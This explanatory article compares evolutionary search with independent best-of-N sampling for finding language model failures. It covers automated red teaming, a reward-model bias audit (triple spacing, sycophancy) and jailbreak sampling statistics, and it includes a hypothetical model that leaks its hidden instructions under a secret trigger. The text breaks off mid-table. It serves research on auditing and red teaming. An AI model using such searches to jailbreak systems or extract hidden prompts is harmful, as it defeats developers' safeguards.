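# Evolutionary search versus best-of-N sampling for discovering language model behaviours: when iteration helps

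## Searching for behaviours: independent sampling and evolutionary loops

Behaviour discovery means finding out what a language model does across the inputs it may receive, especially the things its developers neither intended nor know about. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. If a model reads text in fragments (tokens) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of only ten tokens. Researchers therefore have to guess where to look, and they can organise their guesses in two basic ways. They can draw many guesses independently and keep the best, or they can work in rounds, scoring some guesses and then writing new ones as variations of those that did well.

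Developers can miss harmful behaviours even when they try to anticipate them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

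Some failures are hard to find because they are rare. Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million ordinary conversation-opening questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply from a large chatbot. A few hundred questions are enough to find a failure that common, but one that occurs once in a million questions would probably not have appeared in the whole half million. Other failures are hard to find because nobody has thought of them, so nobody has built a detector for them as they have for offensive text.

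### The parts of a search

The *target* is the model under investigation. It may be a chat model, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) or a reward model (a kind of grader, explained in the worked example below). A *candidate* is one guess under test: a prompt, a program, or a sentence describing a suspected behaviour, which is more naturally called a *hypothesis*. The *proposer* is the language model that writes candidates, and the *scorer* scores them. A scorer can be a short program, a reward model or a judge model (a language model instructed to grade). In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the proposer was a language model called Gopher, the target was a chatbot made by prompting the same model, and the scorer was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive replies.

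The *budget unit* is the quantity an experimenter holds equal when comparing two searches, such as candidates, queries to the target, judge calls or tokens. A *run* is one complete execution of a search from a fresh start (papers often call this a "seed").

The criterion for success depends on the goal. Sometimes the behaviour is known and the search is for a prompt that triggers it, in which case a single hit proves that the behaviour exists. The scorer can then be very simple. Perez and colleagues, for example, mention a Python function that checks whether a reply contains a social security number.

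Sometimes the behaviour is unknown and the search is for a description of it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for descriptions such as "Triple spaces between words", each naming a feature that a reward model might wrongly favour. Scoring is harder here because it requires producing text with and without the feature and comparing the reward model's scores, rather than just feeding the description to the model.

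A developer who wants to repair a model needs a varied collection of failures, and a search that optimizes only for high scores tends to lose variety. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their proposer to provoke offensive replies. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" *Quality-diversity* search, a family of methods from evolutionary computation, addresses this problem. *GAVEL* (2024), a paper on evolving games, describes it as looking for a distribution of solutions instead of a single optimum.

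### One audit, two procedures

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use it to train chat models. The chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chat model towards whatever scores highly. If the reward model has a quirk, the chat model may learn it, so an auditor would like to know about the quirk before training.

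Wang and colleagues audited Skywork-V2-8B, an openly available reward model which at the time of their writing led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of such models. To say that it *wrongly* favours something they needed a second opinion, and they took it from a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a feature A, a rewriting model makes minimal edits to responses so that each exists in one version with A and one without. Two numbers follow:

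- R(A) is the average reward of the version with A minus the reward of the version without it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, a tie counting as one half.

The feature is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, that is, if the reward model favours it and the judge does not. The audit uses the judge in place of human readers, which works only to the extent that the judge's preferences match theirs.

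Suppose the auditor cares about prompts that ask for the assistant's opinion on political events. *Flat best-of-N* goes like this:

1. Sample responses to such prompts from several chat models and record the reward of each.
2. Show the proposer the responses with their rewards and ask which features go with high reward. Collect N candidates in this way, using no candidate's score to write another.
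3. Score all N candidates by computing R(A) and J(A).
4. Keep the best and test them on *held-out data*, meaning prompts that played no part in the search.

Wang and colleagues ran a flat search with N = 320. The proposer wrote 64 candidates from the data, and a model then added four variations of each, so the draws were not quite independent. The search was still flat, meaning that no results fed back into the proposals, because the model wrote the variations before any scoring.

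*Evolutionary search* begins in the same way and then closes the loop:

1. Sample responses, record rewards and have the proposer write a first population, here 64 candidates.
2. Score the population on a small batch of prompts.
3. Discard the candidates that the reward model likes least, then those that the judge likes most. Of the rest keep the 16 nearest the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts.
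4. Show the proposer each survivor with its history and ask for four variations.
5. Put the 64 new candidates together with the 16 survivors, merge near-duplicates, draw a fresh batch of prompts and return to step 2.
6. After five rounds of scoring, keep the best ten and test them on held-out data.

The loop also produces 320 candidates, 64 at the start and 64 in each of four later rounds. *Width* is the number of candidates or runs a search pursues in parallel, and *depth* is the number of rounds. The flat search had a width of 320 and a depth of one, whereas the loop had a depth of five.

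Wang and colleagues traced how the loop arrived at its oddest find:

| Step | Candidate (paraphrased) | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Says some words twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Leaves wider gaps than normal from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Puts three spaces where one belongs | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The line started from a single typo in one of the sampled responses. Its first two members were not biases, since the reward model and the judge both penalised them. A rule that dropped every candidate with a negative R(A) would have ended the line immediately. The loop's filter removes at most the worst 40% on the reward model's score, and a J(A) close to zero probably kept these candidates near the frontier. One variation then made R(A) positive. The figures in each row come from that step's own batch of prompts, so the drop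 from 0.91 to 0.41 is only a rough comparison.

The flat search could have found this only through a lucky guess. In a check on the final candidates, Wang and colleagues measured triple spacing in 0.0% of the sampled responses, so a proposer reading those responses had no example to work from. The flat search allowed one blind variation on what the proposer saw in the data, while the loop needed three in a row to reach the behaviour.

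Flat best-of-N therefore depends on the *hit rate*, the probability that one independent draw shows the behaviour sought, which determines how large N must be. Evolutionary search depends instead on the *improving-edit rate*, the probability that one proposed variation scores better than its parent. If variations of a good candidate are no better than fresh guesses, the rounds mostly add delay.

More rounds also create more opportunities for a *scorer exploit*, a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the scorer without being what the auditor sought. For example, the rewriting model might also lengthen the response when it adds a certain feature. If the reward model favours length, the candidate earns a high R(A) for a reason unrelated to its wording, and the loop keeps it and generates variations of it. A flat search can select the same candidate, but it does not go on to generate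 variations. Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve length, and in the final test they used three rewriters from different companies so that a candidate would be less likely to pass because of one rewriter's quirks.

### Between the two

Many searches fall between flat sampling and full evolution. The closest to flat sampling adds a single round of feedback, which Perez and colleagues call stochastic few-shot generation. They took the half million questions they had already scored and put five of them in the proposer's prompt as examples. They chose each example with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1, so a question at r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one at r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the old ones and were about as varied.

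A search can also use all its samples to refine a single candidate, repeatedly scoring and revising it. Each revision can draw on everything that came before, but a bad start can spoil the whole run. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) use a related method that works in batches, called *sequential conditioned sampling*. The proposer writes a batch of programs, then writes another after seeing a few randomly chosen programs that ran successfully. This repeats for a few generations, after which the search may start afresh. The method never selects by score, which makes it useful for separating any benefit of seeing earlier programs from the benefit of keeping the best ones.

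Beam search keeps a fixed number k of the best candidates in every round and generates several continuations of each. The audit's loop is close to a beam search with k = 16. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for training simulated robots and in effect set k to 1. Each round drew 16 independent samples, and the next round varied the best one. They made five independent runs of five rounds each for every task. Each run is then one draw in a larger best-of-N, so an experimenter with budget left over must choose between starting another run and adding rounds to the current one.

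A beam can fill up with near-copies of one ancestor. The usual remedy is to divide the population into niches. FunSearch (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*) keeps several "islands" of programs that evolve separately. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, sorts candidates into cells by type and keeps the best in each cell, so a middling candidate of an unusual type does not have to compete with a strong one of a common type. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, draws on both ideas (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

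### Where the methods came from

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. For language models, it relied on people writing test inputs by hand until Perez and colleagues used another language model to write them. Later the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, released a dataset of 38,961 attacks for others to study. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) systematically studied independent sampling on mathematics and coding problems. It distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct sample. Coverage kept growing with the number of samples, rising for one small model on competitive programming problems from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Precision did not keep up where no automatic check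 existed. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share answered correctly when a majority vote or reward model chose the answer rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Similarly, sampling a rare behaviour is of little use if the scorer cannot recognise it.

The evolutionary branch comes from genetic programming, which evolved computer programs by changing their code at random. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced the random changes with edits from a language model that had learned from programmers' recorded changes. They planted up to five bugs in a short function and asked each method to repair it in one step. With all five bugs in place, random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, while the language model's edits sometimes succeeded. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*,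 applied the idea to prompts, using a language model for both mutation (altering one prompt) and crossover (combining two). Wang and colleagues cite this algorithm as the pattern for the reward-model audit. At the end of 2023, FunSearch used about a million samples to find, among other things, a larger "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems of the same kind, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how Google uses the system's algorithms in its own infrastructure. All of these except EvoPrompt search for programs, with a scorer that runs the code and measures the result. In a search for behaviours the scorer is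 often another language model, so the results from program search apply there only by analogy.

None of these successes shows whether iteration was responsible, because the best score so far can only rise as a search tries more candidates, even if it samples them independently. When Gideoni and colleagues gave independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling the same budgets as purpose-built evolutionary systems, at least one of the two simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary system in each of the four domains they tried. A fair test of iteration has to give each method the same budget and compare how many of their finds hold up on held-out data.

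## When iteration should pay: a calculation and a diagnostic

Simple arithmetic goes a long way towards predicting when a loop should beat flat sampling. It starts from the hit rate.

### What flat sampling costs

Suppose that each independent draw shows the behaviour with probability p. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

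1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a behaviour has p = 0.001, the first hit takes 1/p = 1,000 draws on average, but an auditor who stops at 1,000 has only a 63% chance of having seen one. For a 95% chance, N must satisfy 0.999^N = 0.05, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 draws. A 99% chance takes about 4,600. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws when p is small. By the same calculation, after N draws without a hit, an auditor can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, though no number of misses proves that p is zero.

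The formula assumes independent draws and a scorer that detects every hit. If the proposer keeps generating the same few prompts, N draws yield less than the formula predicts, and a scorer that misses half the hits halves p.

An auditor with a long list of suspected behaviours cares about the share of the list that sampling turns up, and this share can grow much more slowly than the formula for a single behaviour suggests. Brown and colleagues had noticed something similar with mathematics problems. As they drew more samples per problem, the negative logarithm of the average success rate (nearly equal to the failure rate once most problems succeed) fell as a power law, roughly a·N^(−b). Yet the failure rate on any one problem is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential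 fall on individual problems, both in the mathematics data and in attempts to jailbreak several leading chat models (to get them to break their own rules). They showed that the power law came from the way hit rates vary between problems.

For example, if the hit rates of a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N draws is the integral of (1 − p)^N from p = 0 to p = 1, which is 1/(N + 1). Ten draws leave about 9% of the problems unsolved, a hundred leave 1%, and a thousand leave 0.1%. By contrast, a single problem with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of failure after ten draws but only about a 0.003% chance after a hundred. The average falls more slowly because the problems remaining after N draws are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and there are always some of these.

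Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general result. If the density of hit rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), then for large N the negative logarithm of average success falls as C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of hard problems near zero. The even spread is the case b = 1. If more problems have hit rates near zero, as when b = 0.5, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception to the power law, but its results fitted the theory. All 159 harmful requests got through within the sampling budget, so there was no pile-up of hard cases, and failures fell faster than any power law.

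Sampling therefore still works after the curve flattens, because each missing behaviour has the same low hit rate per draw as it had at the start. A loop is also most likely to justify its extra computation when hit rates are low.

### An invented example

The probabilities in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a chat model reveals its hidden instructions only when a prompt is in Welsh, asks for a poem and contains a table. The proposer includes each feature independently with probability 0.1. A draw has all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so flat search needs 1,000 draws on average.

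Now suppose the scorer rates a prompt higher when it has more of the features, perhaps because the target reveals a little more with each one. The loop keeps the best prompt so far, and each proposal varies that prompt, adding the next missing feature with probability 0.1 and leaving the others in place. On average, each feature then takes ten proposals, and all three take 30.

A proposal costs more than a draw, because the proposer has to read earlier candidates and their scores before it writes. A reasonable figure is six times as much, which is close to the average that Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured in program search. The 30 proposals then cost as much as 180 draws, which is still far below 1,000. The result depends heavily on how many features the behaviour needs:

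| Features needed | Flat search (draws) | Loop (proposals) | Loop (draw-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 240 |

With two features, flat search is slightly better, taking 100 draws to the loop's 120. With four, the loop is better by a factor of about forty. In general, if a behaviour needs m features that each appear with probability q, flat search takes 1/q^m draws on average and the loop takes the equivalent of c·m/q, where each proposal counts as c draws. Flat search needs all the features to appear in the same draw, so their probabilities multiply, whereas the loop can find them one at a time, so the waiting times add. Common features favour flat search. If q were 0.5, the loop would need fewer draws only for behaviours with at least seven features.

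The two-feature result is close enough that a change in assumptions can reverse it. If each proposal has a chance of adding each missing feature, instead of only the next one, the loop needs about 15 proposals for two features, or 88 draw-equivalents, and narrowly beats flat search. For three features it needs about 18 proposals, or 107 draw-equivalents. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of success rather than a good average has slightly more reason to prefer the loop at three features. To reach that 95% chance, flat search needs about 3,000 draws, while the original one-feature-at-a-time loop needs 61 proposals, or 366 draw-equivalents.

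The loop's advantage vanishes if the scorer gives no credit for partial success. Suppose the target's responses show no sign of the behaviour until all three features are present. Every earlier prompt scores zero, so the loop has no basis for keeping one over another, and its variations are no more likely to succeed than fresh draws. It needs about 1,000 proposals, each counted as six draws, for a total of 6,000 draw-equivalents. A target that behaves normally unless the prompt contains an exact secret trigger phrase would be an example.

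The same thing happens if the proposer rewrites the whole prompt every time. Each variation then has all three features with probability 0.001, whatever its parent had, and the total is again 6,000. Losing features only occasionally does much less harm. If each variation keeps each feature already found with probability 0.8, the loop needs about 38 proposals instead of 30, provided it can return to the parent when a variation loses a feature.

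Iteration should help when the direct hit rate is low, the scorer ranks partial successes, the proposer can improve on them without losing what already works, and the rounds don't take too much compute or time. Time matters because a thousand independent draws can all run at once, while each round of a loop can't start until the previous one has been scored.

One part of a scorer can give partial credit on its own. In the line of candidates that led to triple spacing, the credit probably came from the judge, which rated the early candidates poorly. Those low ratings were half of what the auditors were looking for.

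### Measuring the improving-edit rate

An auditor seldom knows the hit rate in advance, and may not know whether the behaviour can be reached in steps. The improving-edit rate is easier to find out, because one or two rounds of the loop are enough to estimate it. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for prompt optimisation, in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites a prompt to improve the target's performance on a task. The results apply to behaviour discovery only by analogy. As in red teaming, the candidates are prompts and the target is a language model, but the scorer in prompt optimisation usually checks answers against a key, which a search for unknown behaviours does not have.

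Their search is a beam search, and its theory uses a few symbols:

- W is the number of prompts that the search keeps from one round to the next.
- k is the number of edits that the proposer writes for each of them, so that a round produces Wk new candidates.
- ε is a tolerance. A prompt is good enough if its true score is within ε of the best score any prompt could reach.
- p* is the improving-edit rate in the worst case: the lowest probability, over all prompts that are not yet good enough, that one edit scores better than the prompt it started from.

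The condition is that p* is greater than zero, meaning that the proposer never gets completely stuck before reaching a good prompt. If it holds, and the beam is full but contains no prompt that is good enough, the chance that a round produces at least one edit better than its parent is at least

1 − (1 − p*)^(Wk).

This is the flat formula with the improving-edit rate in place of the hit rate and the number of edits per round in place of N. Nobody can prove that p* is positive for a given language model. Acharya and colleagues instead recorded what share of each round's edits beat their parents. That share is an average over the prompts the search visited, so it will tend to be higher than the worst case.

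These measurements come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The targets were six models in three tiers of two, ranging from 30-billion-parameter open models to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The same proposer wrote the edits for all six, with W = 4 and k = 3, so each round had twelve edits.

| Target tier | Measured rate at the second step | Chance that any of 12 edits beats its parent | Chance that any of the leader's 3 edits does | Highest-scoring strategy |
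|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.71 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | Beam, 87.5% |
| Large | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | Elitist beam, 65.0% |
| Small | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.51 | Best-of-10, 58.8% |

The third column is not a useful guide because it predicts steady progress everywhere. An edit can beat its parent and still be worse than the best prompt in the beam, so an improvement somewhere in the beam does not mean that the search as a whole has progressed. Acharya and colleagues therefore considered only the k edits of the leading prompt and computed 1 − (1 − p)^k from the measured rate p. This value separates the tiers and ranks them in the same order as the advantage of iteration. They suggest that a loop needs a rate well above 1/k, at which the leading prompt's edits yield an average of one improvement per round. With k = 3, 1/k is about 0.33, which is higher than the small models' rate of 0.21.

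The accuracy figures are too noisy to confirm the pattern. Averaged over the six targets, elitist beam search scored 64.6%, best-of-10 scored 63.3% and plain beam search 62.9%. (Elitist beam search selects from both parents and children, so its best score never falls. The plain version keeps only children.) The comparison used 40 questions and one run per target and strategy. A single question changes a run's score by 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two of these averages is uncertain by about 9 points. Each tier has only two targets, and on the frontier models best-of-3 reached 81.3%, two or three points behind elitist beam search. The rates also vary widely between runs. The two small-tier runs gave 0.33 and 0.08, and the two large-tier runs 0.25 and 0.75.

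The sweep supports a firmer conclusion about token use. Elitist beam search used about 1.06 million tokens per target and best-of-10 about 67,000, or 6% as many, and the difference in accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. These figures overstate the savings from best-of-10 because they exclude the tokens used to score candidates, which Acharya and colleagues describe as the largest part of the total. In a companion run on the frontier targets, elitist beam search built trees of about 40 prompts. If scoring uses most of the tokens, the true gap may be closer to fourfold (40 prompts against ten) than to the sixteenfold gap in tracked tokens.

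### Where the loop did better

Iteration helped more on SST-5, where a model sorts film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Elitist beam search beat the best plain best-of-N result by 3.7 points of test accuracy, averaged over two targets with three runs each. Part of that lead comes from the critique, which best-of-N can also use, rather than from repeated rounds. Before the proposer writes, a separate model reads examples of the target's successes and failures and explains what to change.

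Adding critique to best-of-N raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points at every N from 1 to 15, averaged over several targets. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for this gain is its consistency across N. Elitist search's lead shrank to 3.0 points on one target and 1.8 on the other when best-of-N also had the critique. Greedy search, which keeps a single child each round, and plain beam search both scored lower than critique-guided best-of-N. On this task, several rounds helped only when the search could keep its best earlier prompt. The methods also had unequal budgets, so the experiment doesn't show how best-of-N would have performed with the iterative search's budget.

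The loop's clearest win came on a task closer to an auditor's work. Acharya and colleagues optimised a judge model's rubric (its written marking instructions) to make its ratings agree with those of human annotators. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the judge puts responses in the same order as the humans. The hand-written rubric scored 0.555 on average over six judges. Elitist beam search raised this to 0.674, whereas the best of the best-of-N settings reached only 0.546, below the rubric it had started from. It could do so because their version of best-of-N discards the original rubric. Keeping the original as a candidate would have prevented the loss but not produced the gain that beam search achieved. Up to fifteen one-step rewrites rarely improved on a carefully written rubric, while successive edits guided by criticism did. The three-feature example would lead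 us to expect this pattern when the direct hit rate is low.

The rubric task also limits what an auditor can conclude from a low improving-edit rate. Acharya and colleagues recommend one-shot sampling as a reasonable choice when the rate is low and the task has little room for improvement, but they cite the rubric task as a warning against applying that advice everywhere.

### Reading the rate with care

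Noisy scores can inflate the measured rate of improving edits, because an edit that makes no real difference will still outscore its parent nearly half the time if ties are rare. The large tier's rate of 0.50 could in principle arise without any useful edits. Rescoring the apparent improvements on fresh questions would show whether they are real. This check is worth doing because in one SST-5 experiment the loop gained 5.9 points on the data it used for selection but only 0.1 on the test data.

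The rate at which edits beat their parents also falls quickly. In one SST-5 run, 11 of the 12 edits did so at the second step, at most 3 of 12 did from the third step on, and most steps after the sixth had none. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate had fallen to between 0 and 0.17 by the fourth or fifth step, even for the frontier targets. At a rate of 1 in 12, the leader's three edits contain an improvement less than a quarter of the time. An early measurement is therefore useful for deciding whether to begin a loop, but of little use for deciding how long to continue it.

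When the rate reaches zero, the search may have found a prompt that is hard to improve or be stuck on a poor one, and the rate doesn't distinguish the two. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a beam search that did nothing to keep its prompts varied stayed near 21% for all 13 steps. Three otherwise identical searches, which reserved one or more places in the beam for a prompt with a different parent, passed 92% by the fourth step. Each search was run only once and scored on training data, and reserving places made little or no difference on other tasks, but the results show that a stalled search can score far below what is possible.

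A higher rate of improving edits doesn't always mean a better search, either. The SPLICE proposer sees a record of recent critiques. When Acharya and colleagues lengthened this record from five rounds to ten on SST-5, the share of improving edits rose from 0.20 to 0.31, but the best validation score fell by 2.4 points. They suspect that the longer record confined the proposer to a narrower set of ideas. The higher rate may also be due to shorter runs. The runs with the longer record stopped after about five steps instead of nearly thirteen, and improving edits are most common early on, so a short run will have a high average rate whatever the proposer does.

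### What makes a good proposer

The rate depends on the proposer as well as on the target and the task. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own skill at a task is only a rough guide to how well it will work as the proposer. They ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks: two sizes of route-planning problem, prompts for summarising and for simplifying text, two equation-fitting problems and two sets of bin-packing problems. They ran each model twice on each task for 30 generations, and all models started from the same population on a given task. This evidence, too, applies to behaviour discovery only by analogy, and the two prompt-writing tasks are the most similar to it.

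For comparison, they measured how well each model did without the loop by taking the best of twelve one-shot answers, which is a small flat best-of-N. This score explained about 10% of the variation in final scores, while the *breakthrough rate*, the share of generations that set a new best score, explained about 20%. The comparison favours the breakthrough rate a little, because a run that keeps setting new records tends to finish high.

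Measuring single edits is more informative. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a valid new candidate scored strictly better than the parents the proposer had just read, which is the improving-edit rate. They also measured how far each candidate had moved from its parents, with a distance suited to each task (for routes, the share of connections that differ). In a regression that also included one-shot ability, larger moves were associated with worse final results. Adding the improving-edit rate almost removed the effect of distance and raised the explained variation from 20% to 37%. Large edits seem to do harm because they improve on their parents less often. In the three-feature example, the proposer that rewrites everything and loses what it had already found fails for the same reason.

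The best proposers made small, frequent improvements. Mistral-24B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, ranked seventh of the fifteen on one-shot answers but first after evolution, while GPT-4o fell from first to second. These models are now old, so their ranking is of little practical use, but newer models may also differ in how well they answer in one shot and how well they refine.

To test for causation, Zhang and colleagues paired models of similar one-shot ability and had the weaker refiner write a growing share of the candidates. Results worsened steadily on route planning and bin packing. The effect was smaller and less consistent on summarisation prompts, so the finding may not carry over to searches for behaviours. They acknowledge that swapping the model changes more than its skill at refinement.

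Novelty, measured as the distance from a new candidate to the nearest earlier one, did not predict final scores. It raised the chance of a breakthrough only when a generation's candidates were close together, so that the new idea departed from an already promising region. All eight tasks reward a single best answer, so the result is weak evidence about searches for a varied set of failures.

Breakthroughs also became rarer over the generations, in line with the falling rates in SPLICE. A loop may therefore make most of its gains in the first few rounds. An auditor who logs the improving-edit rate can see when it has fallen close to zero and use the rest of the budget for a fresh run or plain sampling.

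## Reward-model biases: evolutionary search against best-of-N

The reward-model audit by Wang and colleagues provides the most direct comparison of the two methods in behaviour discovery. They gave a flat search and two loops of different depths the same number of candidates, and the deeper loop did best. But each configuration ran only once, and how far the result can be trusted depends on details in the appendices.

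In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. Auditors can test for known biases like these one at a time, but a search is useful for finding biases that nobody has listed yet. The developers of Skywork-V2-8B, the model under audit, described resistance to stylistic biases as one of its strengths, so few auditors would have thought to test whether it rewarded extra spaces.

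### What counts as a bias

The audit rates a feature A by R(A), the average reward it adds to a response, and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as one half. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. For example, if four pairs give reward differences of +2, +1, −0.5 and +1.5, R(A) is 1.0. If the judge prefers the version without A in three of those pairs and calls the fourth a tie, J(A) is 0.125, so A is a bias.

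A simpler definition would skip the rewriting and compare responses that happen to contain A with responses that don't. Wang and colleagues describe it in an appendix but did not use it, because responses with A may be too rare to sample. This comparison would also mix the effect of A with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, they sampled responses from six chat models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. If most typos came from the smallest models, responses with typos would probably be worse in other ways too.

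To save money, they rewrote each response only once, to add the feature, and treated the original as the version without it. This works well when the feature is rare in the originals. But one of the final candidates, praising the user's vigilance as "responsible skepticism", was already present in 33% of them. Both versions in those pairs had the feature, so the measured R(A) probably understates the true effect.

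### From sampled responses to survivors

The proposer first reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and names features that go with high reward. Wang and colleagues reversed the rewards before showing them, subtracting each response's reward from the highest in its group, so that 5, 3 and 1 became 0, 2 and 4. They then asked the proposer which features were more common in responses with *low* displayed scores. A proposer asked to explain apparently low scores will tend to name faults, and the purpose of the audit is to find faults that the reward model scores highly.

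After merging near-duplicates and scoring the candidates, the loop applies two filters. The first removes the 40% of candidates with the lowest R(A), but spares any whose R(A) is above zero. The second removes the 30% with the highest J(A), but spares any below 0.5. Selection near the Pareto frontier then fills the 16 places in "waves". Consider four candidates:

| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | Wave |
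|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2 |
| d | −0.4 | 0.06 | 1 |

Candidate b beats c on both criteria because the reward model gives b a higher score and the judge gives it a lower one. No candidate beats a, b or d on both, so those three form the frontier, which is the first wave. Removing them leaves c, which forms the second. The loop takes whole waves in order until one no longer fits, then fills the remaining places with the members of that wave that have the highest R(A).

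Candidate d is on the frontier although the reward model gives it a low score, and the line that led to triple spacing survived in the same way. Its first member, small typos, had R(A) = −0.40. It had to be outside the bottom 40% to pass the first filter, so about 25 of the 64 candidates in that population must have scored even lower. The next member, repeated words, had R(A) = −0.76, and again about two fifths of its population must have scored lower. Its J(A) was 0.00, the lowest possible value, so no candidate could beat it on that measure.

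Tolerating such candidates will waste some of the 16 places, and the variations that go with them, on features that the reward model penalizes as much as the judge does, because almost anything that makes a response plainly worse will have a J(A) near zero.

The scores were also noisy. When Wang and colleagues later measured triple spacing on 240 pairs from the same topic, the margin of error on R(A) was 0.31. If each prompt supplies one pair, the margin would be about 0.85 on a search batch of 32 prompts and about 1.2 on the first batch of 16. If typo scores are about as noisy as those for triple spacing, a score of −0.40 on the first batch is too small to show that the reward model penalizes typos.

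### Three ways to spend 320 candidates

All three configurations began with 64 hypotheses and differed in how they used the other 256 candidates. The flat search, at depth 1, divided them evenly among the 64. The depth-5 loop generated them in four rounds of 64, with four variations of each of the 16 survivors. The depth-3 loop generated them in two rounds of 128, with eight variations of each survivor.

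Each run ended by selecting up to ten candidates per topic for validation. The comparison tests whether it is better to spread variations evenly across all the first guesses or concentrate them on the ones that scored well. It does not test 320 separate readings of the data, which would be closer to pure independent sampling and might have produced more varied hypotheses.

To compare the results, Wang and colleagues needed a number that rewards a search for finding strong biases but not for finding the same one repeatedly. Their *diversity-adjusted bias strength* starts from the validated candidates and drops any whose J(A) is above a threshold ℓ. It sorts the rest by R(A), strongest first, and turns each description into a vector e of length 1 with a text-embedding model, which places descriptions of similar meaning close together. The score is

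DABS = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max over j < i of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩)

where ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ is the inner product of two vectors, equal to 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The strongest candidate has no predecessor and counts in full. Each later one loses a share equal to its similarity to the closest candidate above it.

Suppose a search finds these three, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | Greatest similarity to a stronger candidate | Contribution |
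|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces | 2.0 | 0.05 | none | 2.00 |
| Double spaces | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Invented quotation | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The score is 2.95, whereas adding the strengths would give 4.5. Double spacing adds almost nothing because the search had already found triple spacing. If the threshold ℓ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the quotation would no longer count and the score would fall to 2.15. Wang and colleagues varied ℓ from 0 to 0.5 and plotted the whole curve, so the result does not depend on one threshold.

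Because the measure compares the wording of descriptions, it can treat two descriptions of the same underlying preference as distinct when they share little vocabulary. A search that found five ways of making a response longer would get credit for most of them.

The depth-5 run did best overall, both on this score and on plots of R(A) against J(A) for individual candidates. The depth-3 run came second and the flat run last.

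### What an equal number of candidates equalises

The appendix gives enough settings to estimate how much compute each run used per topic. The figures below assume one response per prompt and ignore the merging of near-duplicates, which would lower them somewhat.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
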